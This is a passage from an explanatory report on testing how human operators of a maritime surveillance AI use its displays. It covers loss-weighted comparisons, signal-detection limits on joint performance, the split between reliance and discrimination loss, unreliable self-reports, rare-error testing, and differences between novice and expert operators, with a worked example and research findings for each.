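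None of the three articles explicitly requires a live warning for unfamiliar conditions. A provider could satisfy much of Article 13 with a good manual, but an operator would probably struggle to notice unexpected performance, as Article 14 intends, if the display looked the same in fog as on a clear night. *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian case that Blanchard and colleagues describe, also suggests that correct information in one place may not excuse misleading information in another. The tribunal held the airline responsible for what its chatbot had told a customer, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the same website.

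## Testing the display with operators

A display can describe the system's limits correctly without improving the operator's decisions. The service can test whether the display improves them by having operators use it on recorded contacts whose true identity is already known.

### Four results to compare

The test should measure the operator alone, the system alone, and the two together with the current display and with the new one. For 1,000 contacts, 50 of which need inspection, the results might be:

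| | Smugglers missed | Needless trips | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator alone | 10 | 190 | 80.0% | 280 |
| System alone | 5 | 95 | 90.0% | 140 |
| Both, current display | 6 | 90 | 90.4% | 144 |
| Both, new display | 10 | 60 | 93.0% | 150 |

The loss is 1 unit for each needless trip and 9 for each missed smuggler, as before. The new display prevents 30 needless trips, but the operator misses four more smugglers. Accuracy therefore rises, but so does the loss, by 6 units. If the test had measured only accuracy, the worse display would have scored higher.

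The system alone, with the boat going to every flag, does slightly better than the operator and system together. Without that row, the service would have seen only that the system's help halved the operator's loss. It also needs the operator's unaided result to see whether the system helps at all.

These comparisons could come out differently in fog. The National Academies committee called for better methods of testing people and AI together at and beyond the limits of the AI's competence. The service should therefore include foggy recordings and report their results separately.

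The test should also time each decision. A display that adds 20 seconds per contact takes operators more than five and a half extra hours over 1,000 contacts, and a small reduction in loss may not justify that time.

### Why agreement with the system is a poor measure

The simplest measure of reliance is how often the operator's decision matches the system's, but operators with the same rate of agreement can make very good or very bad decisions. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a system that is right 66.7% of the time and a person who follows it 66.7% of the time.

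Their experiment had 12 loan applications, and the AI was right about 8 of them. Someone who followed the AI on those 8 and overruled it on the other 4 would get all 12 right. Someone who followed all 4 wrong recommendations and only 4 of the right ones would also have followed it 8 times, but would get just 4 right, or 33.3%. For a choice between two answers, if a is the system's accuracy and r is the rate of agreement, joint accuracy must lie between

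lowest = |a + r − 1| and highest = 1 − |a − r|

At 90% agreement with the same system, the range is 56.7% to 76.7%. (The paper gives 43.3% to 77.7%, apparently an arithmetic slip.) If the surveillance operator agrees with her 90% accurate system 90% of the time, she could be right 80% to 100% of the time.

A better method is to record her own judgement before she sees the advice. Von Felten and colleagues used a scheme by Schemmer and colleagues that classifies what happens when the two disagree:

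| First judgement | Advice | She switches | She keeps her answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Correct reliance on the AI | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Over-reliance | Correct self-reliance |

The rows show how often the operator switches to the system's answer when it is right, and how often she keeps her own when the system is wrong. Both rates should ideally be 100%. Suppose the system is right in 25 of 40 disagreements. With the current display, she switches in 15 of those 25 (60%) and keeps her answer in 12 of the other 15 (80%). With the new display, the rates are 80% and 60%. She gets 29 disagreements right instead of 27, but she is no better at spotting bad advice. Her total rises because she follows the system more often, and it happens to be right in most of these cases.

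On contacts where an operator's first judgement matches the system's advice, her final answer doesn't show whether she relied on the advice, because she might have given the same answer anyway. These contacts should still count toward the total loss, since they include the errors that neither she nor the system catches.

Asking an operator for a first judgement can change how she uses the system's advice. If she won't have to give one in normal work, the service can collect her unaided judgements in a separate session some weeks earlier, as the researchers did with the pathologists.

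When a task has more than two labels, an operator can reject the AI's wrong advice and still choose another wrong answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* therefore counts an error as recovered only if the person finds the right answer. In its tests, the best display had a recovery rate of 47.5%, so even participants using that display left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

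### How well two independent observers could do

A loss of 144 units is hard to judge without knowing what was possible with the same advice. One benchmark comes from *signal detection theory*, which separates an observer's ability to tell two kinds of case apart from their general readiness to say "yes". The ability is called *sensitivity*, or d′:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. A d′ of 0 is no better than guessing. The surveillance system, which flags 90% of smugglers and 10% of harmless boats, has a d′ of 1.28 + 1.28 = 2.56.

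If two observers make independent errors, the best they can do together is

d′ together = √(d′₁² + d′₂²)

Observers with sensitivities of 1.5 and 2.0 could therefore reach a combined sensitivity of √(2.25 + 4) = 2.5. With equal numbers of both kinds of case and no bias towards either answer, they would be right 77% and 84% of the time alone, and 89% together. They gain because one observer's strong evidence can outweigh the other's weak, misleading evidence. To reach 2.5, they must give more weight to the more sensitive observer, but weighting both equally would still give about 2.47.

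The limit is lower if the system outputs only "yes" or "no", because the operator can't see how strong its evidence is. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* gives an approximation by Meyer and Kuchar that subtracts 0.3 × d′₁ × d′₂ under the square root, which reduces 2.5 to about 2.3. Both formulas assume that the operator and the system make errors independently. If the same blurred image misleads both, the true limit will usually be lower still.

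People fall well short of these limits. In three experiments in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017), a total of 113 people judged whether images contained more blue or orange dots. Each person judged 100 images alone and 100 with an aid that was right 93% of the time. In the first experiment, people were right about 84% of the time alone and 90% with the aid, so they would have done better by always copying it. Across all three experiments, their sensitivity with the aid was 1.00 below the optimum and 0.29 below what they would have achieved by leaving every decision to whichever was more sensitive, the person or the aid.

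A possible explanation, based on one model that fitted the data well, is that people adjusted too little to the aid's answer. When that answer was "orange", they rightly required less evidence of their own before agreeing, but they lowered the requirement only about half as far as they should have. This explanation is tentative because a model in which people settled disagreements by deferring to the aid at random fitted about equally well.

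Bartlett and McCarley also found a rough way to predict the result before a trial. People's sensitivity was close to what it would be if they accepted the aid's answer with a probability equal to its accuracy and otherwise used their own. Suppose the surveillance operator alone would flag 80% of smugglers and 20% of harmless boats. With the system's help, her predicted hit rate is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 80% = 89%, and her predicted false-alarm rate is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 20% = 11%. That is slightly worse than the system alone, whereas an ideal pair could reach about 94% and 6%. The method comes from a single task with one level of accuracy, so the service should check its prediction in a trial.

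As a system becomes more reliable, its operators may fall further short of the best performance possible with it. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (2020), people came close to that optimum with an aid that was barely better than chance, but used a highly reliable one very inefficiently. In *Leaving money on the table* (2025), an experiment with 127 people, participants fell furthest short when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. After a software upgrade, the surveillance operator's decisions could improve while the gap to the optimum grew, so the service should report both the quality of the decisions and the size of the gap.

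### Relying too much or choosing the wrong moments

Signal detection theory gives the size of the shortfall. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) divides it into two causes. The operator may follow the system too often or too rarely overall (*reliance loss*), and may also follow it in the wrong cases (*discrimination loss*). The changes a display needs depend on which loss is larger.

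Suppose the operator and the system disagree about 100 contacts, and all mistakes are equally bad:

| Camera image | Disagreements | System right | Operator right | Times she follows the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 50 | 45 | 5 | 40 |
| Poor | 50 | 15 | 35 | 15 |

The *baseline* is the result of always following either the system or the operator, whichever is better overall. Here that is the system, which is right in 60 cases. The *benchmark* is the best result possible with the available information. Here that means being right in 80 cases, by following the system when the image is clear and the operator when it is poor.

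The operator follows the system 55 times. If she can't tell good advice from bad within each row, she will be right in about 66 cases, 14 fewer than the benchmark of 80. An ideal decision maker who also had to follow the system 55 times would be right in 78. Her reliance loss is 2 cases (80 − 78) and her discrimination loss is 12 (78 − 66). Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the possible gain over the baseline, which is 20 cases here, giving 10% and 60%. Showing her when the camera image is poor would address the discrimination loss, while telling her to trust the system a little less would address only the smaller reliance loss.

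Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI advice. People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but achieved only a small part of the possible gain. They relied on the AI too much, but this explained very little of the shortfall, and nearly all of it came from accepting the AI's advice on the wrong questions.

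They also reanalysed an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Almost every group did worse than the AI alone. The AI was so much better than the people that even an ideal decision maker would have gained little from their judgements, so no display could have raised performance much above the AI's. A service that has already compared unaided operators with the system will know before a full trial whether it faces the same limit.

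The size of these gaps is less certain than their cause. With long texts, almost every case is unique, so the main calculation gave the ideal decision maker credit for patterns that may have been chance, which can make the benchmark too high. Guo and colleagues grouped similar cases together, repeated the analysis and reached the same conclusions.

### What operators report about themselves

Asking operators whether a display helped is cheaper than running a trial, but their answers can mislead. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, published in April 2026, shows why. In its first experiment, 27 students solved visual puzzles in three stages. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation of it in words or as a heatmap. They could change their answer after each stage.

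| Stage | Correct answers | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Accuracy rose when the students saw the AI's answer, but their confidence didn't. The explanation then raised their confidence slightly without a measured gain in accuracy, though with 27 people the experiment could have missed a modest one. A designer who looked only at confidence would have credited the explanation and dismissed the advice that improved accuracy.

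In another experiment in the same paper, ratings did match performance. Eighty students answered logic questions, and those who saw explanations written by a language model were right 72.5% of the time, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the AI's answer. They also gave their display the highest ratings for clarity and understanding. But a service can't know whether ratings match performance until it has measured performance.

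People may also misjudge how much they rely on a system. Participants in *The Devil You Don't Know* (Hood, 2023), a study for the US National Intelligence University, reported relying more on recommendations that came with more explanation, but they did not actually rely on them more.

Even an accurate report of trust doesn't show whether that trust is useful. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* tested people comparing faces with an algorithm's help. Those who said they trusted the algorithm improved more with its help, but they also seemed more likely to accept its mistakes. Questionnaires can still show why a display failed, for example because operators couldn't read a label.

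### When the system is rarely wrong

It is harder to test how operators handle a system's errors when the system is more accurate. If it is right 95% of the time, an operator who sees 40 contacts will see two wrong outputs on average. If she catches one of the two, her estimated rate of catching errors is 50%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 99%, which is too wide to tell whether she catches most errors or very few.

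The surveillance system is wrong 10% of the time, but its most serious error, failing to flag a smuggler, occurs in only 5 of every 1,000 contacts. A random set of 40 contacts therefore has only an 18% chance of including at least one such error.

The most direct remedy is a longer test. To see 20 errors from the 95% accurate system, each operator would need about 400 contacts. At one minute each, that is nearly seven hours, so the service would have to spread the test over several sessions.

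A test can also combine results from many operators. Thirty operators who each see two errors provide 60 responses, which is enough to judge the display but not any one operator. The operators should see different errors. If they all saw the same two, the result would depend on two contacts that might be unusually easy or hard. Bartlett and McCarley used a *hierarchical model*, which estimates the group's average and each person's result together. It moves extreme individual results towards the average when there is little evidence for them.

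A third remedy is to add extra errors to the test and then weight the results by the system's real error rate. Suppose 10 of the 40 test outputs are wrong, and the operator makes the right decision for 90% of the correct outputs and 40% of the wrong ones. Her accuracy in the test is 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 40% = 77.5%. At the real error rate of 5%, it would be 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 40% = 87.5%.

That correction is valid only if she would behave the same way when errors were rarer. But the test system was wrong a quarter of the time, so she may have learned to distrust it. She would then catch more errors in the test than at work and reject more good advice. Jakubik and colleagues' model was 85% accurate, but they chose cases so that it was right only two-thirds of the time, including in three practice cases with feedback. Their participants' trust may therefore have reflected that lower accuracy.

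The service could reduce the distortion by starting with a long run at the system's real accuracy and saving the extra errors for the end. If operators don't find out which outputs were wrong, they will have less reason to change their behaviour. The service could also vary the number of errors between groups to see whether this affects how operators respond.

The order of conditions also matters. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reports that the aid's reliability affected performance less when reliability levels were mixed at random. If real fog lasts for hours, the test should group the foggy contacts together, because a random mixture might hide a display's ability to help operators adjust.

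### Signs that a display is not helping

Four problems are worth looking for in the results:

- Operators take longer but make no better decisions. They may be reading the new information without being able to use it.
- Operators ignore the display. In two of the dot experiments by Bartlett and McCarley, the aid gave a number showing the strength of its evidence, but people did no better than those who saw only its answer.
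- Operators make the same choices at every confidence level. The test needs contacts on both sides of the action threshold to reveal this, because an operator with a 10% threshold should send the boat at both 43% and 70%.
- The gains disappear with practice or under workload. A display may seem helpful in the first hour because it is new, or on a quiet shift because operators have time to study it.

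To check for the last problem, the service can test operators again after several weeks and add radio calls and more contacts to some sessions. If operators ignore a score, redesigning it may not help. In *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, Bartlett and McCarley found that presenting an aid's advice in different formats did not change how much people depended on the aid.

An average can also hide a gain in some cases and harm in others. A researcher who studied radiologists told MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, that AI assessments had no average effect on the radiologists' accuracy. The radiologists were more accurate when the AI was confident, especially that a case was negative, but less accurate when it was uncertain. A service that saw only the average might abandon the display instead of testing a version that withholds the advice when the AI is uncertain.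 The service should report results for each confidence band as well as overall.

### Volunteers and trained operators

Most experiments in this field used students or people recruited online, because trained operators are scarce and expensive. These participants can show whether a symbol is readable or a sentence is confusing, but they are less useful for estimating how much a display will help someone who already does the job well.

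*Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* compared novices with certified airport screeners. An aid that marked possible threats significantly improved the novices' detection but not the screeners', who were already much better without it. Testing only novices might therefore have overstated the aid's benefit to screeners. However, the difference in the aid's effect between the two groups narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06).

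Professionals can also respond differently to advice, which a trial with volunteers could easily miss. Hood found that people who considered themselves non-experts accepted more recommendations when the presentation changed each time, while self-described experts engaged only reluctantly with more sophisticated algorithms. Experienced professionals were more accurate when they could choose how much explanation to see, whichever level they chose.

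Professionals seem to share some of the weaknesses found in volunteers. Clinicians were as susceptible as non-experts to biased instructions in the mental-health experiment, and the radiologists' training did not protect them from being misled by uncertain AI advice. If volunteers make serious errors with a display, the service should assume that operators might too, until it has tested them. Success with volunteers is weaker evidence about operators, because volunteers have no established working habits for the display to disrupt.

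A coastal service may have only a dozen operators, too few for a separate group to test each display. Each operator can instead use both displays, with half starting on the old one and half on the new, so that practice doesn't favour either. The contacts should be different but equally difficult on each display, because operators might remember the answers to any they had already seen. Volunteers can test the designs first to help eliminate the weaker ones, leaving the operators' limited time for the best two.

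Testing trained operators in a simulator won't reveal every problem. The National Academies committee describes an AI system for detecting diabetic eye disease that matched human specialists under controlled conditions but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand. Problems in the clinics' working environment were discovered only in the field. The surveillance room may have glare on the screens, a slow data link or a supervisor who expects a boat to be sent for every flag. The service should therefore watch operators at work before it designs the test, then run the new display on live traffic for a trial period while operators still use the old one to make decisions.
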